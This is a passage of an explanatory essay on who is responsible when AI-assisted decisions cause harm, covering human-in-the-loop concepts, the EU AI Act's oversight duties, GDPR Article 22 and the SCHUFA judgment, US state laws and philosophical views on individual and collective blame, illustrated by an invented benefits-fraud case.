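# Individual, collective and relational responsibility for decisions made with AI

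## What a decision loop is and what responsibility means

In a decision made with AI, a computer system might score a loan application, a scan or a job candidate, and a person then approves or overrules the result. When such a decision does harm, lawyers and philosophers usually look for one person who was in control and can answer for it. Critics of this approach argue that the person who approved the result may have had far less control than their job description suggests. They also argue that responsibility for what several organisations and a machine produced together may not belong to a single person.

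In an invented case, a ministry that pays benefits uses a model to look for fraud. A supplier trained the model, which scores every claim, and the ministry set the threshold score at which the model flags a claim as suspect. A caseworker confirms or rejects each flag, and payments stop only if he confirms it. His target is 80 cases in an eight-hour day, which leaves six minutes for each. He confirms a flag on a claimant who has done nothing dishonest, and she loses her income.

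### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The caseworker is what people now call a "human in the loop", a phrase from control engineering. In a control loop, a device measures what a machine is doing, compares the measurement with a target and feeds back a correction, as a thermostat does. A person can be part of such a loop, as when a gunner keeps a sight on a moving aircraft.

Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, searched old publications by hand for the phrase and its variants. The earliest clear use they found is in a 1958 report of the US Naval Research Laboratory, though they suspect that people were already using it in the 1940s. The setting was missile fire control, where the worry was that human behaviour varies. Birmingham and Taylor observed in 1954 that an operator adapts to whatever controls he has, which compensates for bad designs but means that no fixed equation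 can describe his behaviour. They wanted his task to be as simple as possible, ideally no more complex than that of a simple amplifier. Birmingham also wanted mechanical parts to replace people wherever feasible. If safety required a person to monitor the machine anyway, he was to take over a mechanical part's work when he could do it more efficiently.

The phrases then spread and took on new meanings. Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo programme, listed "man out of the loop" among the catchphrases of 1963, and by 1988 it was military jargon for a control system with no human presence. By 1993 machine-learning researchers were using "in the loop" for a person who trains an algorithm. "On the loop" came later. The earliest example Anderson and Fort give, from 2000, concerns touch devices for exploring virtual museum objects, and by 2011 the phrase described a person watching software plan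 drone missions. The phrases have long been used in the debate on autonomous weapons, where, as *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) points out, the difference between "in" and "on" bears on whether a use of force is lawful. In 2019 an expert group of the European Commission used the phrases to define grades of oversight. Under its definitions, a person in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle, a person on the loop monitors the system and can intervene in its design, and a person "in command" oversees everything about the system, including whether to use it.

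Anderson and Fort find two conflicting pictures of the human being behind all this. In one, the human is a component, and good engineering replaces components with cheaper or steadier ones. In the other, the human is an overseer who stands outside the system and keeps it in check. The expert group kept only the overseer, but organisations still remove people from automated processes while relying on those who remain to keep the processes ethical. One of Anderson and Fort's examples is the safety driver of a self-driving car, who can press a red button to stop it. By the 2019 definition, this person is in command. Anderson and Fort propose a different scale, from 111 to 333, which rates how far people take part in making a technology, and the safety driver scores 112 or 113 on it.

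They conclude that the loop phrases are unfit for ethical use. That seems too strong, because a phrase with a muddled past can still be given a precise meaning, as Baum and Laux try to do with a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. This involvement is constitutive, meaning that it is part of what makes the decision, and Baum and Laux compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process reaches a decision by default, but the person could step in to prevent, change or override it. This involvement is corrective, and they compare it to a switch.

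Suppose one computer carries out its suggestion only after a person approves it, and another carries out its suggestion unless a person vetoes it within a set time. An older scale of automation puts these arrangements next to each other, at levels five and six. But Baum and Laux classify the person who approves as a gate and the person with the veto as a switch, however routine the approval has become.

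A person's place in the loop also depends on the process. A car may need the driver's confirmation to change lanes, choose its own route unless the driver objects, and brake in an emergency faster than any driver could react. The driver is then in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for route choices, and neither in nor on the loop for emergency braking. Similarly, in the benefits case, the caseworker is in the loop for stopping payments, but he has no part in the scoring, and the system does not flag claims below the threshold for him to judge.

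Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for someone with real preparation and a real opportunity to monitor a system and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially, so a person who clicks "approve" without judgement is in the loop but is not an overseer. They interpret the duty of oversight in the EU's AI Act in a similar way. In looser use, an overseer is anyone assigned to monitor a system and to accept, override or stop it. The looser sense is better for debating whether anyone can do the job, because it does not settle the question by definition.

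### Six things "responsible" can mean

The word "responsible" also has more than one meaning. *Hart on Responsibility* reproduces a story about a drunken sea captain told by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whose list of the word's senses is where many later writers start. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, but he got drunk every night of the voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship. The word first refers to a duty that came with his post, and then to his part in causing the disaster.

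Hart ended up with four senses, Vincent, in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, with six, and Hart's contemporary Joel Feinberg, according to Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, with ten or eleven. The right number depends on the purpose. Disputes about AI need at least these:

| Sense | Meaning | An example that separates it from its neighbours |
|---|---|---|
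| Causing | Contributing to an outcome | A toddler knocks over a candle and starts a fire |
| Blameworthiness | Deserving moral criticism | Someone betrays a friend's secret and breaks no law |
| Answerability | Being open to a justified demand for reasons | A surgeon explains why a patient died, and the explanation clears her |
| Role | Having the tasks and duties of a position | A captain has charge of the passengers' safety on an uneventful voyage |
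| Liability | A legal duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment | A careful manufacturer pays for an injury from a defective product |
| Forward-looking responsibility | A duty to bring about or prevent something in future | A passer-by sees a swimmer in difficulty and ought to help |

Causing is the easiest of these to establish. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, use a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. By that test, the supplier's training, the ministry's threshold, the model's flag and the caseworker's confirmation all caused the claimant's loss, so causing alone cannot determine who is to blame. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion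 that he had no reason to expect. He may well be blameless even though he caused the explosion.

Answerability is the sense of responsibility that readers most often confuse with blame. Gardner thinks Hart and Feinberg both put too much emphasis on blame and punishment. For him, responsibility at its most basic is the ability to give an account of oneself as a rational being, through either a justification (there was good reason to do it) or an excuse (there was good reason to be in the state that led to it). The account need not succeed, but when it does, the person escapes blame by exercising responsibility, so the two can't be the same thing. The table's definition of answerability adds a second party who has a right to ask for the account.

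An organisation can assign roles badly. Porter and colleagues propose that a role should be clear, suit its context, be something the actor can do with the support available, and not conflict with the actor's other duties. A driver who must take over instantly from an autonomous car has a role that nobody can perform. On their account, an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise.

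### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

Blame usually requires that a person be able to grasp what bears on the action and be able to direct his or her own behaviour. Philosophers call these the knowledge condition and the control condition. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds them at the core of Hart's argument and traces the idea back at least to Aristotle. The man at the switch met only the control condition, while a passenger who sees the crash coming meets only the knowledge condition. Ignorance does not always excuse, since an engineer who failed to look for a foreseeable risk may be negligent. Philosophers disagree about how much a person must know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* discusses whether blame requires awareness that the act is wrong, or only the capacity to become aware of what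 makes it wrong.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, asks what happens to these conditions when a machine learns. He argues that the manual for an ordinary machine lets the operator know what it will do, so control passes from the maker to the user, along with responsibility. For example, the user is responsible if a candle burns normally and the house catches fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

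Machine learning disrupts this handover in stages. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct any of them. A neural network's behaviour depends on numerical weights that training has adjusted. Nobody can read the behaviour off the weights, so people infer what the network has learned from test cases and know less about it. A system that keeps learning in use is also harder to control. Its surroundings keep changing it after delivery, and because it learns by trial and error, some errors are part of the design. Matthias imagines lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower. One day they leave an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lifts will eventually reach the best average waiting time, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait. A responsibility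 gap is a harm of this sort, for which someone seems to be owed an answer although no one meets the conditions for being responsible.

Matthias mostly has unattended machines in mind. He considers a human in the loop in a footnote about automated cancer diagnosis, but sets the idea aside because the machine is meant for places that have no expert. The benefits case does have a person at the screen. A model that its supplier trained once and then left alone also doesn't drift as the lifts do. But the opacity still applies, as does a remark near the end of his paper that supervision is impossible when the machine has more information than the supervisor or works too fast for a person to follow. We can't tell from Matthias's argument whether six minutes with a flag gives the caseworker enough knowledge or enough control.

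Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, sorts the replies to Matthias into three groups. Some philosophers accept the responsibility gap as permanent. Others accept it but try to bridge it, either by assigning responsibility indirectly to designers and operators or by treating the human and the machine as one unit. A third group denies that the gap exists. The dispute depends on how much control blame requires. Matthias's argument works only if blame requires full and direct control. Khomkhunsorn holds that partial or indirect control is enough, so people who chose to deploy a risky system can be to blame for what it does. On this view, the remaining harms are accidents, as when a careful driver hits a pedestrian who has run into the road. Khomkhunsorn worries more about a different gap, in which people who work with AI stop seeing its results as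 their own.

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of finding a responsible person when many people each contributed a little. It differs from the responsibility gap, in which no candidate qualifies, because there are too many candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives the classic example of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports all contributed. Leveson and Turner, who analysed the events, found it hard to blame any one person, since each failure might have been harmless without the others.

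Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, affects the knowledge condition through the overseer's own judgment. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing also uses the term for trusting machines too little.) In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. Two nearby warships had identified the aircraft correctly. Their captains did not dispute the cruiser's identification, because they thought its advanced Aegis system gave its crew information they lacked.

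### One person, or something larger

Individualism about responsibility is the view that only individual people can be responsible, so a group's responsibility is nothing over and above that of its members. In a 1948 passage quoted in the Alan Turing Institute's *Collective and Distributed Responsibility*, the philosopher H. D. Lewis wrote that "it is the individual who is the sole bearer of moral responsibility". He called collective responsibility barbarous. An individualist can still call a company guilty, as long as this is shorthand for the guilt of people in it. Porter and colleagues take roughly this view as a simplification. They count institutions as moral agents, but treat that agency as reducible to the agency of the people inside them.

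Each rival view changes the unit of responsibility, the kind of thing that answers for a decision. One treats an organised body, such as a ministry or a court, as a group agent that forms judgements and acts on them by its own procedures, and can be at fault in its own right. Another treats the human and the machine together as the decider. Relational accounts still hold the person responsible, but as someone whose autonomy and responsibility depend on relations to others. The widest view spreads responsibility, mainly of the forward-looking kind, over everyone who shares in the conditions under which AI is used.

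These views sometimes seem to clash only because their defenders are answering different questions. Who decides, who oversees, who answers and who pays are separate matters, as the example of a speed camera shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing describes how automation has moved such decisions from officials who deal with the public to the managers and computer experts who turn the law into algorithms. Those managers and experts decide, in effect, who gets a fine. A technician may watch over the camera. The driver who wants an explanation reaches a clerk who can change nothing, and if the fine was a mistake, the refund comes out of public money. People may also pay when nobody is at fault. Matthias notes that society often bears the cost of such accidents collectively, through taxes and insurance. In the benefits case, the ministry could repay every missed payment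 without anyone telling the claimant why her money stopped.

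## What current law expects of the human overseer

Critics of human oversight rules often say that lawmakers imagine an autonomous individual who understands the machine, judges its output independently and overrules it when it is wrong. Ben Green, who surveyed government policies on oversight, objected that people cannot do what these policies require. The criticism combines two assumptions, that one person can do the job and that this person should answer for the result. Legislators can make either assumption without the other.

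### A task for persons, duties for organisations

The EU's AI Act applies its oversight rules to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits, so the fraud model in the benefits case would almost certainly count as one. Under the Act, the provider is the body that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the body that uses it. The supplier is therefore the provider, the ministry is the deployer, and the caseworker is neither.

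Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, providers must design a high-risk system so that "natural persons" can oversee it effectively while it is in use. "Natural persons" is the legal term for human beings, as opposed to companies and public bodies, so a ministry cannot meet the requirement by having a second program check the first. Paragraph 4 lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

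- understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to monitor it and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in a particular case not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely

This is very close to the person the critics describe. But the list sets out what the provider must make possible when it supplies the system. If an overseer misses an anomaly because the screen design hid it, the provider may have broken Article 14, but the overseer has not. The provider might build in a measure, such as a display of the data that raised a claimant's score, or it might instruct the ministry to take one, such as having someone senior look at the highest scores.

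The item on automation bias is the weakest of the five. The drafters knew that people rely too much on machines, and they named the problem in the text, which is more than most legislators have done. But they ask only that the overseer be aware of this tendency, and a person can be aware of it and still give in to it. The caseworker may know that he is inclined to accept flags, but he still has only six minutes for each one.

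Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in camera footage against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the only place where Article 14 requires more than one overseer. Each person still does what a single overseer would do, and the paragraph does not require them to discuss the match or reach a joint view.

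The rule also has a wide exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum systems, which are exempt if EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. In those fields a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so a legislature may drop the second check where a mistake would do the most harm.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The ministry must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Competence and training depend at least partly on the caseworker, but only his employer can give him authority and support. On paper he has authority, because he can reject any flag. It is much less clear whether a target of 80 cases a day leaves him with the necessary support. The ministry could point to another paragraph, which leaves deployers free to organise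 their own resources. The Commission has to issue guidelines on both articles, and they may settle how much time is enough.

The other duties in Article 26 fall even more clearly on the organisation. The ministry must follow the supplier's instructions and make sure that the input data are relevant and representative, as far as it controls them. It must monitor the system, report serious incidents, and suspend use if it has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk of the kind the Act defines. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell claimants that it uses the system in decisions about them. The Act's penalties apply to "operators", a term that includes providers and deployers but not their employees. The overseer and the deployer are the same only where the deployer is one person, such as a doctor in her own practice who buys a diagnostic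 system and oversees it herself.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Older systems have longer to comply. If the ministry starts using its model before December 2027 and does not significantly change the design, it has until 2 August 2030.

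The Omnibus also weakened a duty that has applied since February 2025. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI with an understanding of its risks. According to the preamble, they now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy. Until the high-risk rules apply, this weaker duty is the AI Act's main provision for training the caseworker.

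### When the score is already the decision

Data protection law deals with human oversight through the rights of the person affected. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the exception is contract or consent, the person can still at least demand human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The duty to respond belongs to the "controller", the body that decides why and how to process the data, and the employee who reviews her file carries out that duty on the controller's behalf.

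The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having software do all the work and a clerk approve each result, then claiming that a human being decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved.

SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the judgment calls OQ. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it weighted them, which it said were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information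 and that its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner in Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

The Court examined three conditions. First, there must be a decision, and the Court held that this concept is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Second, the decision must be based solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that the calculation met this condition. Third, the decision must significantly affect the person. Here the Court relied on the German court's finding that a poor score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases". When a score plays such a determining role, the agency that produces it has already taken a decision under Article 22.

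The CJEU also explained the problem with SCHUFA's reading. If only the bank made the decision, only the bank would owe OQ an explanation of the logic involved, and the bank generally does not have that information. SCHUFA would have the information but no duty to give it. This is a problem of answerability, as described in the previous section. The Court solved it by requiring the explanation from the body that has the information, and did not mention any individual bank employee in its reasoning.

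The judgment is about data protection rights and doesn't determine who is to blame for a bad loan decision. It also depends on evidence of what lenders do with the scores in practice, so a bank whose staff regularly departed from them would be in a different position. A score that is treated as a decision can still be lawful, but only if one of the exceptions applies and the safeguards are in place.

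If the ministry runs the model itself, the benefits case has no separate scoring company, unlike OQ's. That may matter because the Court stressed the risk of a gap where three parties are involved. The claimant could still argue that the flag was the real decision if caseworkers confirm nearly all flags. The ministry would answer that a person reviewed her file. Even if she won that argument, national law could authorise the automated decision, and the preamble to the GDPR mentions fraud monitoring as a possible ground. Such a law would have to include safeguards, including a right to human intervention, but that could return her file to a caseworker who has six minutes to read it.

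### A regulator's doubts about the overseer

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has challenged the idea that human overseers act independently. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) discusses several common assumptions that the EDPS considers wrong or unsafe, including the assumption that operators have the authority to decide. Operators may formally hold that authority but not use it, because they fear the consequences if the machine later turns out to have been right, or because they feel unqualified to question its output. Some managers also take the authority away, as at Polish job centres where staff could in theory override a profiling system.

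The EDPS also questions the assumption that a decision stops being automated once a human supervises it. It thinks that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. It recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations presume that the process is automated and treat the system as if it were acting alone. That would include the ministry with its own model, which the SCHUFA judgment may or may not cover. But this is a recommendation, and the EDPS says that it is not offering any legal interpretation.

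The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The operator needs a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, enough agency to override the system when appropriate, and "fitting intentions", which means actually trying to prevent harm and unfairness. Article 14 covers most of this, but none of the five abilities it lists corresponds to intentions. The omission is understandable, since a supplier can't build good intentions into a product. But an employer can damage them, because the EDPS says time limits, cost limits and profit targets shape what operators try to do. The caseworker's daily target therefore affects his intentions as well as his time.

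The report then adds that it does not aim to give individual operators "the sole responsibility for meeting the above conditions". Responsibility here means the work of making oversight effective, which the EDPS divides among organisations, providers and operators, rather than blame. The EDPS discusses blame in a different passage, where it compares overseers to pilots. After a crash, people often speak of "pilot error" and overlook poor training, bad procedures or a confusing cockpit. The EDPS argues that supervisors of automated systems should not become scapegoats in the same way. If a controller misses an alert, investigators should ask why there were so many alerts as well as why the controller failed to act.

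In May 2026 the EDPS turned this analysis into a self-assessment for EU institutions, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. Several of its items would change the caseworker's job a good deal:

- Failures lead to a review of root causes.
- More than one person independently oversees decisions with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights, with a documented way to break ties.
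- Operators can halt the entire system if they suspect a systemic problem, without risk of reprisal.
- Each operator has a maximum workload per shift.
- The organisation measures how often overseers detect errors and override the system.

The checklist includes a limit on workload, but the ministry's figure is a target for the caseworker to reach. His powers are also narrower than those in the checklist. He can reject individual flags, but he cannot stop the model if he suspects it is wrong about a whole class of claimants.

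In the checklist, the EDPS also warns about relying on oversight. It considers a system deficient if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, and says that such a system should not go into use until it is fixed. Like the 2025 report, the checklist is not binding, and the EDPS says explicitly that it is not a tool for assessing legal compliance. The checklist is good evidence that at least one European regulator doesn't think a human overseer is enough on their own, but it isn't evidence that the law requires anything better.

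### American rules on firing, frontier models and weapons

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed a law that addresses humans who merely approve a system's output. According to the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, Senate Bill 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, will prohibit employers from relying "solely" on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers employers that rely "primarily" on a system's output. They must direct a human to corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews.

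Suppose that tracking software in a warehouse scores a packer as too slow and recommends dismissal. A reviewer now has to check the score against other evidence. The employer may not use the score if the reviewer finds that a broken scanner failed to count half of the parcels, or if the reviewer cannot corroborate the score. This requirement is more concrete than "oversight" because it specifies what the reviewer has to look at and what follows if the evidence is missing.

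The statute does not define "primarily", so an employer could skip the corroboration by saying that the score was one factor among several. California courts could do what the CJEU did and look at how often employers follow the scores in practice, but nobody knows yet whether they will.

All the duties fall on the employer. According to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, an employer that has relied primarily on a system must tell the worker in writing that it did so, that a human corroborated the output, and whom to contact for more information. The worker can also ask for a description of the personal data the system used. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) lists the state's labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors as the enforcers. The law is narrower than a bill the governor vetoed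 in 2025, which would also have covered hiring and promotions.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), signed on 6 July 2026, regulates companies that develop the most advanced AI models and addresses catastrophic risks from those models. It does not cover a clerk who approves a score. According to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the act goes further than similar laws in California and New York because it requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the annual audits begin a year later.

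Developers must also publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Under these rules, one organisation checks another. The act treats individual employees as possible whistleblowers and creates confidential reporting channels and legal protection for them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A legislature can therefore regulate AI without assuming an individual overseer, at least where the danger lies in the model rather than in a single decision.

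The US military's rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, puts much more weight on individuals. The January 2023 version requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The directive does not require a human in the loop, although people often read it that way. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it permits such weapons under certain conditions. The human judgment may come earlier, when a commander decides where and for how long to use the weapon.

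The directive also requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The AI Act does not impose this kind of personal duty on overseers. At the organisational level, several senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. The personal duty also applies to commanders, so a commander who sends out an unsuitable weapon cannot leave all the responsibility to the operator.

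### Who has to pay

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive holds manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, so liability rules, like oversight rules, need not place all responsibility on the overseer. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not show that the manufacturer was at fault. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

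Under one provision, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when a third party, such as the human overseer, also contributed to the damage by an act or omission. If defective software recommends ten times the right dose of a drug and a nurse approves it, the manufacturer cannot offer the patient half the compensation and tell him to get the rest from the nurse. The manufacturer may afterwards have a separate claim against the nurse or the hospital under national law.

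The directive would be of little use to the benefits claimant because it does not cover purely financial losses, such as her lost income. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. If the episode had made her ill, she might have a claim for the illness, but she would have to show that the model was defective.

A second proposal, the Commission's AI Liability Directive of September 2022, might have helped people with claims based on fault. Under it, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could in some circumstances have presumed that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output. Parliament and the Council never adopted it, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

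The proposal's preamble excluded cases in which an AI system only gave information or advice and a human being then assessed it and acted. The Commission reasoned that such damage can be traced back to a human act, so causation is no harder to prove than it would be without AI. This is the clearest example in these texts of the assumption that the critics attack, which is that the advice does not influence the person's assessment. The EDPS, however, warns that people often accept such advice because it comes from a machine. The benefits claimant's case would probably have been excluded, since a caseworker assessed the flag and confirmed it.

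Without that directive, fault-based claims depend on each member state's national law. In many legal systems, an employer must pay for harm its employees negligently cause at work, so even a careless overseer would often not pay.

### How far the claim holds

Lawmakers expect people to oversee individual decisions, usually one at a time, and Article 14 describes a highly capable overseer. Providers have to design their systems for such a person, and deployers have to train, authorise and support one. The drafters did not assume that capable overseers were already in place, but they did assume that these measures would work, which is a prediction about human behaviour. The EDPS's checklist suggests testing this by measuring how many errors overseers catch, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to do so.

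The claim is weaker on who must answer for a decision. The AI Act, the GDPR and the Californian law all impose duties on organisations, and the Illinois law doesn't provide for an overseer. Directive 3000.09 comes closest to what the critics describe, because it addresses commanders and operators personally. Still, none of the EU rules protects an overseer from a disciplinary hearing, a negligence claim or a prosecution under national law. From December 2027, a ministry that gives a caseworker too little time may breach Article 26, and may also discipline the caseworker for confirming the wrong flag.

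## The case for holding individual people responsible

A ministry can pay a penalty, and a caseworker can receive a reprimand, without anyone working out who is morally to blame for the claimant's lost income. Individualists think only individual people can be to blame, each for something he or she did or failed to do. They need not blame the caseworker, and may blame a manager, an engineer, a minister or several people at once. The better versions of their view are mostly about how to identify the right people.

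### Why guilt might belong only to persons

Lewis (1948), in *Collective Responsibility*, attacked the idea of group guilt when theologians were describing all of humanity as guilty and people were debating the guilt of Germany. He starts from the principle that nobody can be responsible, in the ethical sense, for what someone else does. If people literally shared responsibility, he argues, everyone in the group would deserve the same praise or blame. A German who had opposed the regime would be as guilty as one who had served it eagerly, and the distinctions that ordinary moral judgment depends on would disappear.

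Lewis thinks loose language hides this. Suppose a hardened criminal and a reluctant novice burgle a house. An acquaintance with a grudge against the owner gives them information, somebody else covers their escape, and a dealer sells the goods. People say all five share responsibility for the burglary, but Lewis sees several crimes, with each person guilty in proportion to his own part. The acquaintance could be the worst of them, even though he may never be prosecuted.

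Lewis treats social injustice the same way. His contemporary Gomperz had argued that when a poor woman steals a loaf to feed her starving children, society is as responsible as she is. Lewis replies that "society" is an abstraction. The woman alone is to blame for the theft, if anyone is, and her circumstances may excuse her completely. Other people are to blame for leaving her destitute, each only as far as he or she could have helped. In the benefits case, confirming a flag without reading the file would similarly be one wrong, and setting a target that leaves no time to read it would be another.

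The argument about equal guilt only works against people who think a group's guilt passes equally to every member. Someone can hold a company guilty without thinking its cleaners are. Against this view, individualists can use Narveson's (2002) point in *Collective responsibility* that if guilt belonged to the group and did not reduce to the guilt of its members, nobody could justly distribute blame or punishment among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* traces two further claims to Lewis and the sociologist Max Weber: that groups cannot form intentions, and that they cannot be blameworthy in the sense that moral responsibility requires. Downie, in another paper called *Collective Responsibility*, takes a halfway position, accepting that some actions of a collective cannot be analysed into the actions of its members but denying that the collective's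 responsibility for them is moral.

Lewis does not object to penalising groups for practical reasons, as when a teacher punishes a whole class because he cannot find the culprits. So he could accept the AI Act's penalties on deployers and deny only that they show who is guilty.

He sets the bar for guilt too high. He says people are morally guilty only of conduct they themselves considered wrong. A caseworker who sincerely trusts the flags would be innocent, and so would a manager who had never wondered whether six minutes was enough. This standard is very lenient towards thoughtless people, and in a large organisation it would excuse almost everyone. To blame anyone in the benefits case, an individualist has to count negligence as well.

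### Many hands and the usual excuses

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), but he did not think it ruled out holding individuals responsible. He rejected two common ways of dealing with the problem. The hierarchical model assigns responsibility to whoever stands highest in the chain of authority. According to unsigned study notes, Wikisum's *Thompson*, he objected that superiors have imperfect control over their subordinates. The collective model assigns responsibility to everyone in the organisation equally, or to the organisation alone, so it does not distinguish officials who protested from those who went along.

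Thompson's alternative is personal responsibility, under which officials are responsible for an outcome to the extent that they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. An official either helped to cause the outcome or did not, but ignorance and compulsion come in degrees, so one official can be more responsible than another. Thompson (2004) adds in *The Problem of Many Hands* that an official's share of compensation need not match their degree of fault.

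Most of the work lies in rejecting excuses. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, goes through several that the people in the benefits case might well offer:

- "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." The caseworker could say this truthfully, since a colleague with the same target would probably have confirmed the same flag. But the colleague could say it too, and so could everyone else in the office, until nobody was responsible. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient action been present.
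- "I didn't know." This fails if the ignorance was deliberate or negligent. A manager need not have foreseen this mistake about this claimant. It is enough that she should have known that mistakes of this kind were likely, as they are when people have strong incentives to work fast.
- "I had no choice." Officials who say this usually mean that they did not choose the range of options. They still chose within it, and critics should ask which alternatives were realistically available.

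He also recommends describing outcomes narrowly. After an oil spill, it may be impossible to find anyone who caused "the environmental harm" but fairly easy to find the people who skipped the usual safety precautions on the well.

This approach gives junior staff some protection. Thompson judges low-level bureaucrats by what an average bureaucrat could accomplish in the circumstances, according to a review of his book *Restoring Responsibility* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. That seems fairer to the caseworker than comparing them with someone heroically independent.

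Thompson also thinks that inquiries do harm when they refuse to name anyone. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) discusses the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which deliberately assigned no individual blame. One of its chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. The commission blamed a "failure of imagination" and complained that "information was not shared". Anyone redesigning the agencies could not learn from this which officials had failed to share information, or whether they were careless or worked in offices that made sharing difficult.

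### Answering for what subordinates did

Command responsibility is the best-known legal doctrine for holding one person responsible for what many did. In international criminal law, a commander can be criminally responsible for his troops' crimes if he had effective control over them, knew or should have known about the crimes, and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. An individualist can read this as a rule about the commander's own omission, which makes it consistent with Lewis's principle even though it looks like an exception. Lewis reasons about political leaders in the same way. In his view, a prime minister who offers to take the blame for a colleague does not become guilty of what the colleague did, though he is guilty of something if he encouraged or condoned it.

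Holding superiors responsible also need not excuse their subordinates. *Difference-making and the control relation that grounds responsibility in hierarchical groups* (Himmelreich, 2023) begins with the death of Gueffroy, the last person shot at the Berlin Wall. Courts later convicted both East German soldiers and party leaders.

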